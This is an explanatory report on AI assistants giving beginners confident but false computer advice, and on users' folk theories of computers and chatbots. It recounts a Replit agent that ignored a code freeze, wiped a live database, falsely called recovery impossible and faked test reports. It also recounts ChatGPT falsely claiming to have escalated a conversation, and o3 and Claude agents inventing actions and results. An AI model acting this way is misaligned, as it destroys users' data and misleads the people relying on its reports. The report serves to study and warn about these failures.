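# Confident false technical advice from AI assistants to people who know little about computers

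## What happens when an assistant gives a beginner confident but false advice about a computer?

People now ask AI assistants everyday computer questions, such as how to free up space on a laptop, whether a message is a scam, or how to get a deleted file back. An assistant here means a conversational system that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage plausibly. This includes chatbots, the support bots on company websites, and coding agents, which can also write software and run commands on a machine. Assistants get some of these questions wrong, and their wrong answers often read just like their right ones. People who know little about computers may struggle to tell them apart, and they can lose files, money or control of an account if they act on a wrong answer.

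One well-documented case comes from July 2025, although the person in it was not quite a beginner.

### The Replit case

Replit, a California company, sells a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions, a practice called "vibe coding". It promoted the service to people who cannot program. One promotion featured an operations manager "with 0 coding skills", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses, spent about nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran a database command anyway and wiped the production database, the live one rather than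 a test copy. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then wrote that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not support databases. It said that recovery was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also denied that any automatic backups existed. All of this was wrong, and on 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked.

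Replit's public documentation had the right answer at the time. The technology news site The Stack quotes the quick-start guide, which said that a rollback would revert edits "as well as any database changes". The feature was two months old. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post for Neon, the company that supplies Replit's databases, explains how it works. Neon keeps a history of every change to the data, and this history survives even if the live database is wiped. When a user picks a saved checkpoint, Replit requests a copy of the database from that moment and pairs it with the code from the same moment. If the user confirms, the copy replaces the current database.

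Lemkin had assumed that the app's preview and live versions used separate databases, as they would at most professional software companies, but they shared one. He also seems to have believed the agent's claim about the rollback, at least for a while. SaaStr reports that the claim "nearly prevented data recovery", and Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he "would have challenged that and found out … it was wrong."

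The Stack was unsympathetic and suggested that he should have read the manual. That is partly fair, but someone who asks a product's own agent about the product has some reason to think that its answers draw on the manual. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, conceded that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", in a post that TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes. The missing documents explain why the agent lacked the right answer, but not why it answered "impossible" when the accurate reply would have been that it did not have the answer.

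Replit quickly began to give each app separate development and production databases, so that an agent working on the code could no longer destroy live data. It also started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss a project without altering it. It then gave the agent access to its documentation and redesigned the database pane to make the two databases easier to tell apart, according to the change log entry *August 1, 2025* (Replit, 2025). A week later, according to *August 8, 2025* (Replit, 2025), the product began to suggest when to roll back, which helps people who would not think to ask. None of these changes addresses how sure the agent sounds when it lacks the facts.

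Most of the public record of this case consists of Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. He did not publish his exact prompts or the whole exchange, though Masad confirmed the deletion. The app was a demo, though it contained real data. Lemkin is also an experienced technology investor. Fortune calls him a software engineer, but TechTarget identifies him as the lead seed-stage investor at a venture capital firm. He had an audience on X, a reply from the chief executive within days and, as heise online reports, a promise of compensation. A beginner alone at home would have had none of these. The case shows in unusual detail how the harm comes about, but a single publicised incident cannot show how common such advice is.

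### From the claim to the damage

The case has six linked parts: a false claim, how confidently the assistant states it, the user's mental model, whether the user can check the claim, the user's action, and the damage.

The agent falsely claimed that a rollback could not recover the data. Its confidence is a separate matter, because it could have made the same false claim with a warning. Overclaiming means stating something with more certainty than the speaker's evidence or accuracy supports. The agent clearly did this when it said "impossible" without access to the relevant documents. It could have hedged by using words that signal doubt, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". It could also have abstained, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right is too low.

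Calibration is how closely an assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. If an assistant gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An assistant can be perfectly calibrated without showing users which answers to doubt, for example if it is right 80% of the time and says it is "80% sure" of every answer. To help users spot the errors, its confidence must be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

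Whether a claim convinces someone depends partly on their mental model, which is their internal picture of how a system works and what it will do next. Lemkin believed the system had two databases, but it had one. A folk theory is an informal mental model that people build from experience, hearsay and analogy, and that many people without training in the subject share, such as the idea that deleting something destroys it for good. People can easily believe a false claim that fits a folk theory, even with little other evidence. For example, an agent that had just wiped a database falsely reported that it had wiped the backups too.

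Lemkin checked the agent's answer by running the rollback. This gave him ground-truth feedback, which means learning from a source other than the assistant whether its answer was right. Challenging the agent, as he told Fortune he would do next time, is a weaker test. Assistants tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with what the user says or seems to want even when it is mistaken, so an assistant may withdraw a claim under pressure whether or not the claim is true.

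Reliance is acting on an assistant's answer, while trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. Someone may tell a survey that chatbots are untrustworthy and still type in the command a chatbot suggests when their internet connection fails. Overreliance is acting on a wrong answer, and doing nothing counts as acting here. In Lemkin's case, it would have meant giving up on the data. Soto gives the usual length of the stored history as up to seven days, so if Lemkin had believed the agent for much longer than that, its false claim that recovery was impossible would probably have become true without any further mistake.

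Coding agents can also do harm without giving false advice. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who knew only a little web code, which made him much closer to a beginner than Lemkin. He was running Google's coding tool Antigravity in a mode that executes commands without asking. A command meant to clear a project's temporary files ran on the top level of his D drive instead and deleted everything on it. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* covered a similar accident, in which Anthropic's assistant Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. In both cases the assistant correctly reported the deletion afterwards. Baude recovered his files through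 Dropbox, and the photographer had most of his on another drive. The deletion at Replit was a similar error, but the false statement that followed it could have made a recoverable loss permanent.

### Four kinds of false claim

False claims about computers differ in what would show them to be false, so it is useful to sort them by subject.

| Subject of the claim | Example of a false claim | What would settle it |
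|---|---|---|
| How a technology works | The padlock in a browser means that the website is honest. (It means that the connection is encrypted.) | An independent reference work, or a person with training |
| What a product can do | Replit's rollback does not cover databases. (In July 2025 it did.) | The product's current documentation, or a harmless trial |
| Which steps to take | Switching off the firewall is a safe way to get a printer working. | The outcome, including the parts of it that do not show on the screen |
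| What the assistant itself did or can do | The agent has destroyed every version of the database. | The files, logs and backups themselves |

One message can mix several of these. The agent's message to Lemkin was wrong about both the product and the agent's own actions. Claims about the agent's own work had also misled him before the deletion. He had complained of invented data and false reports of test results, and heise online describes a report in which the agent wrongly listed almost all systems as working. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is also generated text about itself, and nothing outside the conversation supports it, although several news stories presented it as a confession.

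Claims about products can also become false when the product changes. Replit has changed its rollback since 2025. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects "Database" under the additional options, and even then it restores only the development copy. Restoring the live database takes a separate procedure, which is limited to 7 days of history on the Core plan and 28 on the Pro and Teams plans, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. The claim that a rollback also restores the database was correct when the agent denied it, but it would now mislead a beginner. An assistant that had learned the old rule from outdated web pages could repeat it with complete confidence.

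### Why a beginner often cannot check

With many kinds of bad advice, people notice the mistake fairly soon. Wrong directions lead to the wrong street, and a bad recipe tastes bad. Bad advice about computers is harder to notice, because much of what goes wrong is invisible or shows up late.

A beginner may believe false advice because the device still works, even though that doesn't show whether it is secure or its files are backed up. Suppose a user wants to watch a home security camera from work, and an assistant recommends opening a port on the router to the whole internet (a port is a numbered channel through which a machine accepts network connections). The user follows the steps and the camera works, so the advice seems right, but there may be no sign of the exposure to strangers for months, if ever. Similarly, a computer with no backup works just like one with a good backup until the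 disk fails, and by then the user may not remember who told them their files were safe.

Interpreting evidence takes knowledge, even when it is on the screen. Replit's *Development and production* warns users about a setting that reads "REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production". The label describes Replit's own platform, and the workspace is not connected to the production database, although a reasonable person would conclude that it is. A careful beginner who checked an assistant's claim against that setting would come away more confident and less accurate.

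To check the claim about rollback, a user has to suspect that backups exist outside the database, know what the feature is called, and find the right page. Beginners often ask an assistant because they don't know such terms, and asking the same assistant again gives them no independent evidence.

### The opposite error

Distrusting assistants altogether would also harm beginners, because they would reject correct advice. A user who ignores a sound recommendation to install a security update stays vulnerable to attack, and one who doesn't believe a correct statement that a file can be recovered may spend a weekend recreating it.

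Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who follows every answer acts on 20 wrong ones, while a user who ignores every answer loses 80 right ones. A user who ignores half the answers at random acts on about 10 wrong ones and loses about 40 right ones. If following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as ignoring a right one, the three users suffer 200, 80 and about 140 units of harm respectively. If the two errors are equally harmful, the totals are 20, 80 and about 50. Ignoring every answer can therefore make sense when following a wrong one would do great harm, but ignoring right and wrong answers at the same rate never does better than the better of the two extremes. The aim is for users to follow right answers more often than wrong ones, because they can't improve on both extremes otherwise.

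A user who doesn't know whether an answer is correct can sometimes still tell how long it would take to test and what the risks would be. According to Soto, Replit users could preview an old checkpoint on a temporary copy of the database without touching the live one. If the agent had been right that recovery was impossible, Lemkin would have lost a few minutes by trying it.

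## What do people without technical training believe about how computers work?

People rarely test an answer that makes sense to them. Whether an answer makes sense to a beginner depends on how they already think computers work. Researchers have studied such beliefs for decades, at first with devices much simpler than a computer.

### Why a wrong theory can last

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two theories that people in Michigan held about their thermostats. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. One man compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. Engineers regard the valve theory as wrong, since the furnace runs at a constant rate and setting the dial to 85°F won't bring a cold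 house to 68°F any sooner.

The evidence on how many people think like Bill is thin. Of the 12 people Kempton interviewed in detail, 2 described the full valve theory and at least 3 described part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of the residents said turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions came first. Kempton estimated from all this that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

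The valve theory lasts because it mostly works. It correctly implies that higher settings burn more fuel, so turning the heat down at night saves money. It also leads people to turn the dial up in very cold weather, which helps in houses where the outlying rooms lose heat. People who hold the feedback theory can do worse. One woman's husband argued that a lower setting at night saved nothing, because the furnace would need so much fuel to reheat the house. He understood that the thermostat is a switch, but he had no theory of how a house loses heat. People who believe the valve theory adjust the dial a lot and waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down, but neither problem gives them an obvious reason to doubt the theory.

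It is also hard to talk people out of such a theory. During the interview, Bill formed a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later, he told Kempton he had forgotten it. Three other people said they had repeatedly failed to convince a spouse that turning up the thermostat doesn't heat the house faster. One correct sentence from an AI assistant may also fail to change someone's mind about a theory that has worked well for them for years.

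Folk theories are informal and often incomplete, but they still help people predict what a system will do, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026). Wash and Rader (2011) made the same point about computer security in *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, noting that a "wrong" model sometimes leads to a good decision.

### Viruses and hackers

*Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight models of security threats in interviews with 33 home computer users who had no training in computer security. Wash chose them to get a wide range of views and refined the questions over several rounds, so the interviews show which ideas exist but not how common they are.

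| Model | What the person pictures |
|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | Something harmful, with few details about who makes it or what it does |
| Viruses are buggy software | Faulty programs that nobody designed to do harm, and that act only when someone runs them |
| Viruses cause mischief | Pranks that annoy people and make the computer run badly |
| Viruses support crime | Tools for stealing personal and financial information |
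| Hackers are graffiti artists | Skilled young people who break into computers to show off |
| Hackers are burglars | Criminals who take financial information from whichever computer offers an opportunity |
| Hackers are criminals after big fish | Professionals who target only rich or important people |
| Hackers are contractors | Skilled people who work for criminal organisations and go after large databases |

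Each model makes some security advice seem sensible and some pointless. Someone who thinks viruses are buggy software will see why they should be careful about installing programs, because they believe a virus can do nothing until somebody runs it. But the same person will find it odd to hear that just reading a web page can infect a computer.

Someone who thinks that viruses help criminals has a good reason to run regular scans, since a program that copies bank details may cause no symptoms. Backups seem less useful to them, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. This reasoning is sound for theft but overlooks ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. A good backup is one of the main defences against ransomware.

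Under the big-fish model, criminals target only the rich, so nearly all the advice is pointless for an ordinary household. A retired teacher who believes this would see little reason to install updates. Wash found that people used their models to justify ignoring expert advice, and he argued that this partly explains why botnets persist. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker uses against other targets. The attacker wants each computer's connection and may have no interest in its files, which would surprise someone who thinks hackers want valuable data. If an assistant wrongly told this person that nobody would bother to attack a home laptop, it would confirm what they already thought.

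Thompson and McGill (2017), in *Mining the Mind*, tried to measure how common these ideas are by turning Wash's models into a questionnaire for 609 US adults, who ranked the possible answers. When asked whom hackers target, 54% ranked "anyone" first and 35% ranked opportunity first, meaning "it could be me". At most 11% gave first place to either of the two answers in which hackers want only rich people or large databases. Few respondents therefore chose the beliefs that most readily excuse doing nothing, though some may have recognised the better answer only when they saw it listed.

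Thompson and McGill also grouped the respondents by how similar their answers were. They found two groups for viruses, crime (76% of people) and mischief (24%), and two for hackers, independent operators (52%) and organised crime (48%). They deliberately looked for a small number of groups, so Wash's finer distinctions may still be real. But the eight models are probably best read as a list of ideas that people combine.

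### No theory, or the wrong one

Some people have hardly any theory of how computers work. In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed US internet users (1,993 people, according to Thompson and McGill) about their security beliefs and the precautions they took. Thompson and McGill list the five beliefs in the survey: viruses create visible problems, people can protect themselves against viruses, computers catch viruses on the internet, hackers target home users, and hackers target others. Many participants held their beliefs about viruses and hackers only weakly, and these people were the least likely to say that they took precautions.

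On average, people in the survey with firm beliefs reported doing more to protect themselves than people with vague ones, although the beliefs were simple and some were at best half true. Both the beliefs and the habits were self-reported, and the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Someone with little interest in computers might have neither firm beliefs nor good habits. Still, the result counts against the idea that folk theories are the main obstacle to security.

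People with a wrong mental model probably react to advice differently from people with none, even if their laptops are equally unprotected. Suppose an assistant says that a computer with no symptoms has no virus. Someone who thinks of viruses as pranks has a reason to agree, because a prank that nobody notices is pointless. They also have a reason to reject the true statement that a virus can run unnoticed for months, unless the assistant first explains why anyone would write such a virus. Someone with no mental model has no grounds for rejecting either statement. They may well accept whichever one they hear first or whichever is stated more confidently, and they may not remember it long enough to apply it next time.

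If this is right, an assistant's confidence matters most to people who have no model of how computers work, while people with a wrong model care more about whether the answer fits it. To be corrected, the first group needs an explanation, and the second needs a new model that solves the same everyday problems as the old one. These are inferences from the two ideas, since Wash and Rader did not give anyone advice and watch what happened. Experiments that do so come later in this report.

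The largest survey suggests that uncertainty is more common than firmly held false beliefs. In *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?*, Herbert, Becker and colleagues (2022) questioned 12,351 people, roughly 1,000 in each of 12 countries. Participants rated true and false statements on eight security topics from "fully disagree" to "fully agree", or chose "I don't understand the statement". For many of the misconceptions, large numbers of participants neither agreed nor disagreed. One widespread misconception was that regularly changing a password is important for an account's security. Many employers enforced that rule for years, so people who believe it may be remembering expert advice that is now out of date.

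Country of residence predicted misconceptions better than any other factor Herbert and colleagues examined. That is a problem for this field because most research on misconceptions used participants from Western countries.

The method also affects how many theories researchers find. An interviewer who keeps asking how something works will usually get a theory, even if the person has to invent one on the spot. Bill told Kempton that he didn't have the feedback theory "until your questioning forced it upon me". In a survey, someone with a definite but unusual theory may find no statement that matches it and tick the middle of the scale. Interviews therefore probably overstate how many people have a worked-out theory, and surveys probably understate it.

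### The internet, encryption and private browsing

In *My Data Just Goes Everywhere*, Kang, Dabbish and colleagues (2015) interviewed people with and without a computer science background about how the internet works, and found that the two groups pictured it differently. One participant, quoted by The Living Library, described going online as "asking the Internet for information", after which the internet sends people to wherever the information is and brings them back. This is a fair description of how browsing feels, but it leaves out the internet provider, the owner of the Wi-Fi network and the company behind the website, each of which can see a different part of what the user does. Someone who doesn't know about them cannot work out who can see what, and many misconceptions about privacy tools are mistakes about who can see what.

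Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In an interview study by Krombholz and colleagues, which Herbert and colleagues summarise, participants confused encryption with authentication, which means proving who someone is. Some thought the second step of an online banking login was an extra layer of encryption. Participants also underestimated how much protection HTTPS provides. HTTPS is the encrypted connection that browsers have traditionally marked with a padlock, and participants said they had never noticed such indicators.

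Another interview study in the same summary, by Abu-Salma and colleagues, was about end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Participants believed that others, especially the company running the service, could break it, and that text messages and email were more secure than instant messages. According to *Understanding User Awareness and Behaviors Concerning Encrypted DNS Settings* (2022), several studies have found similar doubts about encryption, and some people misunderstand the phrase "end-to-end encryption".

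People overestimate the protection they get from private browsing, which mainly stops the browser from keeping a record of the session on the device. When Wu and colleagues gave people browsing scenarios, participants expected private mode to block advertisements, viruses and tracking, including tracking by the network provider. In a US study by Story and colleagues, participants believed that private mode would prevent hacking by making the device hard to find. More than half believed that a VPN, which sends a user's traffic through another company's server over an encrypted connection, would stop hackers from getting into their devices.

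*Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) describes two earlier US surveys, of 200 and 5,710 people, and in each about a third of respondents had not heard of private mode. Another study tested the explanations that browsers show when a private window opens, and none of them corrected users' misconceptions. Assistants may have the same difficulty, since they also mostly show people text. *Make the Voodoo Box Go Bleep Bloop* (2025), a study of what people know about microchips, describes a slightly more encouraging result from a comparison of six ways to show users how a messaging app protects them. Simple text was good enough, although people's existing expectations had a stronger influence on what they believed.

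These results may mean that many people treat security as a single quantity, like heat in the valve theory, and believe that private mode, a VPN and a second login step each add some. A trained person asks what a tool protects and from whom, so they can tell that "private mode keeps your employer from seeing which sites you visit" is false, but the claim sounds right to someone who believes private mode simply adds security. Folk theories can also make people too suspicious. If an assistant correctly says that a messaging company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, a user who believes that companies can break any encryption may go back to ordinary text messages, which lack that protection.

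There is less evidence about what people believe happens to deleted files, even though beliefs about deletion mattered so much in the Replit case. The eight topics in Herbert and colleagues' survey do not include deletion. In *I feel stupid I can't delete*, Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017) studied how people delete data from cloud storage and how they cope with the difficulties. The person quoted in the title could not get rid of data, which is the opposite of Lemkin's problem. The idea that deletion destroys a file for good is a plausible folk theory, but it is not safe to assume that most beginners believe it, or that they believe it about cloud storage as well as the recycle bin on a laptop.

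### How much do these theories explain?

Wash's interviewees used their models to justify ignoring advice, but people can also decide to ignore advice first and justify the decision afterwards. To show that the models cause behaviour, researchers must at least show that people with different models act differently.

Thompson and McGill asked about half of their sample, 299 people, which of five recommended security practices they followed on their phones and tablets. Those who thought of viruses as a criminal business followed 2.26 on average, against 1.97 for those who thought of them as mischief, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). People who saw hackers as organised criminals followed 2.41 practices, against 2.01 for those who saw them as independent operators (p = 0.034). That difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it was one of six comparisons,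 so it could still be due to chance. Even if it is real, the belief may not explain the behaviour, because people who already take security seriously may read more about organised crime.

The thermostat research has a similar gap. Kempton had hourly records from 26 houses in New Jersey, and in one of them somebody adjusted the dial at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, which fits the valve theory. But he had not interviewed these families, and he noted that a family argument about the temperature could equally explain the constant changes. Bill did not always act on his theory either. He believed that a high setting would warm the house faster but sometimes refrained because it felt sinful. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, a later study, collected a year of radiator settings from 47 flats. People in about a quarter of the households hardly touched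 the controls, so their behaviour did not show which theory, if any, they held.

Inconvenience and habit explain some security behavior that folk theories do not. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* reports an online survey of 902 people about 30 recommended practices. People were more likely to adopt practices that ran automatically, or that they carried out by hand, than practices that kept interrupting them for a response. Annoyance explains that pattern more easily than a folk theory about hackers does. Resignation is another obstacle. Herbert and colleagues mention interviews with 59 users, many of whom believed that they could do nothing to protect their accounts.

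Folk theories probably affect which advice sounds reasonable more than whether people keep following it. If so, they may matter more when someone asks an assistant for help than they do in surveys of security habits. A person who asks how to get rid of a virus warning already wants to act, and the answer usually involves a few steps they can take immediately. Following those steps takes little habit or repeated effort, so whether the person does so depends a lot on whether the answer sounds right. No study in this section tested this idea directly. The next section covers beginners' theories about the assistant itself.

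### Do experts behave more safely?

Security experts and non-experts report clearly different ways of protecting themselves. OPLIN (2015), Ohio's public library network, described a survey in which Google researchers compared 231 people who had worked in or studied computer security for at least five years with 294 non-experts from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The answers were self-reported, and experts know which answers make them look competent. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) records that researchers repeated the study ten years later, so the 2015 figures are no longer the best guide to what either group does.

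Technical knowledge without security expertise gives much weaker protection. Kang and colleagues found no direct relationship between a technical background and the precautions people took, although technical participants were more likely to secure their connection. People who were aware of more threats took more precautions, and this awareness seemed to predict precautions better than technical training did. In another study that Herbert and colleagues describe, master's students in computer science judged whether a website was genuine by its look and feel and overlooked whether its address was correct.

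*MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, cites one study that found software developers were more at risk from malware than other groups of users, and another that linked overconfidence in one's security skills to riskier downloads. Developers may also install more software, which would expose them to more malware whatever they believed.

Trained people also have folk theories, and can trust them over the evidence. Thompson and McGill recount a 1994 explosion that killed 11 miners at an Australian coal mine. There had been signs for six weeks that the coal was heating, but the experienced people in charge discounted them, apparently because they all believed that coal takes six months to heat to a dangerous level. Lemkin made a similar mistake about Replit's databases because he knew how professional teams work, and a complete beginner would not have made it.

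## What do people believe about how the assistant itself works?

Most people had used search engines for years before they tried an AI assistant, and many think of the assistant as a better search engine. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about privacy and asked what they thought happened between the question and the answer. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", which picks out keywords, looks them up on the web or in a database copied from the web, and combines what it finds. Four described something closer to magic, where a message goes in and an answer comes out. "I just use it," one said. "I mean, I never thought about that before."

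Six others, all with technical backgrounds, said that the program produces its answer one word at a time, predicting each word from the ones before it, which is roughly correct. Zhang and colleagues call this the "stochastic parrot" model, after a critical nickname for programs that string words together by probability without regard to meaning.

The interviews were about privacy, so they don't show how the participants handled wrong answers. The table gives inferences from each model about errors, repeated questions and sources, not the participants' own words.

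| Model | If an answer is wrong | If the user asks again | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Nothing explains it, so the user can't tell which other answers to doubt | No particular expectation | Unknown |
| Super searcher | It found a bad page, or the user chose the wrong words | The same answer, unless the pages have changed | A page that the user could find too |
| Predictor of text | A plausible sentence happened to be false, which can occur on any subject | Possibly a different answer | Perhaps no single source, and a citation could be invented as well |

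People who think of the assistant as magic can judge an answer by little except how it sounds. They may also read too much into a mistake. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp and colleagues of how people react to nonsensical answers. Users with a computing background or a lot of practice treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny.

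Some people combine several mental models of the assistant. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 26 middle-school girls compared ChatGPT to Alexa, to Google and to a calculator. About half judged its wrong answer to a long multiplication correct, and one pointed out that calculators had done such problems for years. Even more of them, 73%, judged ChatGPT's wrong instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs correct. The instructions came as four numbered steps, and some girls gave the numbering as a reason for their judgment. The girls saw only screenshots, so they couldn't try the steps.

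The view of an assistant as a text predictor is also incomplete. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that a language model is only one part of the product people use. Developers add instructions, search tools and sometimes the ability to run commands. Someone who thinks of an assistant as fancy autocomplete may not expect it to be able to wipe a drive.

### Twenty people using Copilot

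*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the search-engine belief. The researchers watched 20 students at King's College London, 17 of them women, use Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in a sidebar of the Edge browser. The students were aged 19 to 51 and had used other assistants but not Copilot. They thought aloud while they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a trip to a nearby city. Then they answered questions about how Copilot worked.

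Most often, they thought that Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results. They generally assumed that it chose the most popular information, by which some meant Google's top results, others the pages with the most clicks, and others whatever claim turned up most often. They were often wary that advertisers might have paid for a place among the citations.

When Copilot gave a bad answer, these participants tried another prompt, just as people usually try other search terms when a search engine finds nothing useful. They often blamed themselves for the bad answer and thought a better prompt would have produced a good one. Almost everyone had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some wrote as much as possible, because they expected a detailed prompt to get a detailed answer. Others split the task into short prompts, because they thought Copilot missed things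 in long ones. They had learned these methods by trial and error, from friends or on social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the companies that make assistants.

Users who blame the prompt are sometimes right, since a vague question can get a vague answer. But this also protects the assistant's reputation, because a user who blames the wording has no reason to doubt the assistant's other answers. The valve theory of thermostats, which holds that a higher setting heats a room faster, survives in a similar way, because people can easily blame the problems it causes on something else.

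Participants commonly expected the same question to get the same answer in the future, as long as Copilot's sources stayed the same. That would be reasonable for a database, but Lin explains that an assistant's model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the product then picks one, often with some randomness. Identical questions can therefore get different answers even if nothing on the web has changed.

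Users who don't know that an assistant can answer the same question differently in a new conversation miss an easy way to spot errors. If it says in one conversation that a deleted file is recoverable and in another that it isn't, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the advice is correct, because the assistant can repeat a mistake.

Citations reassured the participants most of all. On factual questions, they trusted the cited links whatever website they led to, and often felt no need to open them. One said they would not "go the extra step" when the answer already contained the information they needed. Another had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and took one of the links to be a reliable health service page. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to offer "Sage and Thyme" training in how to talk to people in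 distress. The participant still thought Copilot's claims were correct because they sounded logical, but began to wonder.

A citation helps only if the user opens it. Seymour and colleagues read through the conversations and found that bad citations looked as plausible as errors in the text. Users who treat a link as proof lose the chance to notice either.

The participants knew that assistants invent things, and said they would check anything with real consequences. They usually checked by searching the web, which is also where they thought Copilot got its answers. A search can expose an answer that no page supports, but if Copilot accurately summarised an outdated page, the user may find the same page again.

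This was a small study of students, who are used to academic papers with mostly sound citations. Neither task involved computer advice. The researchers had demonstrated Copilot by asking it about the day's weather, and Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", so the participants had good reason to associate it with a search engine. Xu, Le and colleagues (2024) found similar habits in *New contexts, old heuristics*, for which they visited 52 people aged 18 to 24 in Bangalore and the New York area in 2023. These young people judged AI answers by rules of thumb they had learned on search engines and social media.

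### Where the search belief goes wrong

The participants were largely right about Copilot. It runs a Bing search and gives the results to the language model, which uses them to write the answer. Many other assistants now search the web too. For these products the belief leads to some sensible habits, such as checking how old a source is.

When an assistant answers without searching, the answer comes from the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted. *PatchLens* (2026) includes a test question for non-experts about how a chatbot with no search tool produced a correct answer. One of the wrong options is that the model looked the fact up in an internal database. There is no such database, and the model produces true and false answers by the same process. A confident reply about a menu setting therefore doesn't mean that the assistant found the setting described anywhere.

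Even after a search, the assistant writes new sentences, which can go beyond what the cited page supports. Some questions cannot be answered by searching the web, such as whether the assistant has just deleted someone's backup or passed their complaint to a human. A user who thinks the assistant looks up its answers may assume it has checked its own records, which may not exist.

### False claims about the assistant itself

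None of the 20 Copilot users asked it how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data. If they had, the reply might not have been reliable. The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, shows how wrong an assistant can be on such questions. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and work tasks. Then, over about three weeks, it convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He had no history of mental illness. He kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who discuss the case for a psychiatry podcast. He eventually stopped believing it with help from another assistant, Google's Gemini.

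Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later read all of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports his findings. After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now" so that OpenAI could review it, and said that it had submitted several critical flags. According to Futurism, when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT replied that the conversation had automatically triggered an internal alert. In fact, ChatGPT could not send a conversation to anyone for review and had no access to the system that flags conversations.

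Adler knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability when he worked at OpenAI. But ChatGPT claimed so insistently to have it that he wondered whether OpenAI had added it since, and he had to ask the company to be sure. He could not settle the question from his technical knowledge because the answer depended on what OpenAI had recently built. Brooks, who had less knowledge to draw on, also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, but according to Adler their replies were mostly generic or irrelevant.

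OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress. That doesn't directly address the false promise, which could harm someone who isn't in distress. If a support bot tells a customer that it has reported a hacked account, the customer may stop trying to report it to a person.

Other false claims are about tools or equipment. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 that could not run code, but the model wrote that it had run code on its own laptop. The version that OpenAI released came with tools for running code and browsing the web, so "I ran the code" could be true of that version. Users would need to know which tools their version had to judge that claim, but they could safely reject any claim that the model had its own laptop.

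In AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers and a shared group chat, the same model claimed to own a phone and told the other agents they could rely on it to call venues for an event, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. When asked for the results of a public vote on its leadership, it made up a favourable result without checking, though nine of the 13 votes had gone against it. Another agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages for its online shop, until a fan wrote in to say that none of this had happened.

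In dozens to hundreds of hours with each of 16 models, Tekofsky found no case where an agent's written reasoning stated an intention to lie. One likely cause of o3's false statements is that it often invented a placeholder when it lacked a real detail, such as an account name. The system later compressed its notes, and the warning that the detail was made up probably got lost.

### Why an assistant may not have the facts about its own product

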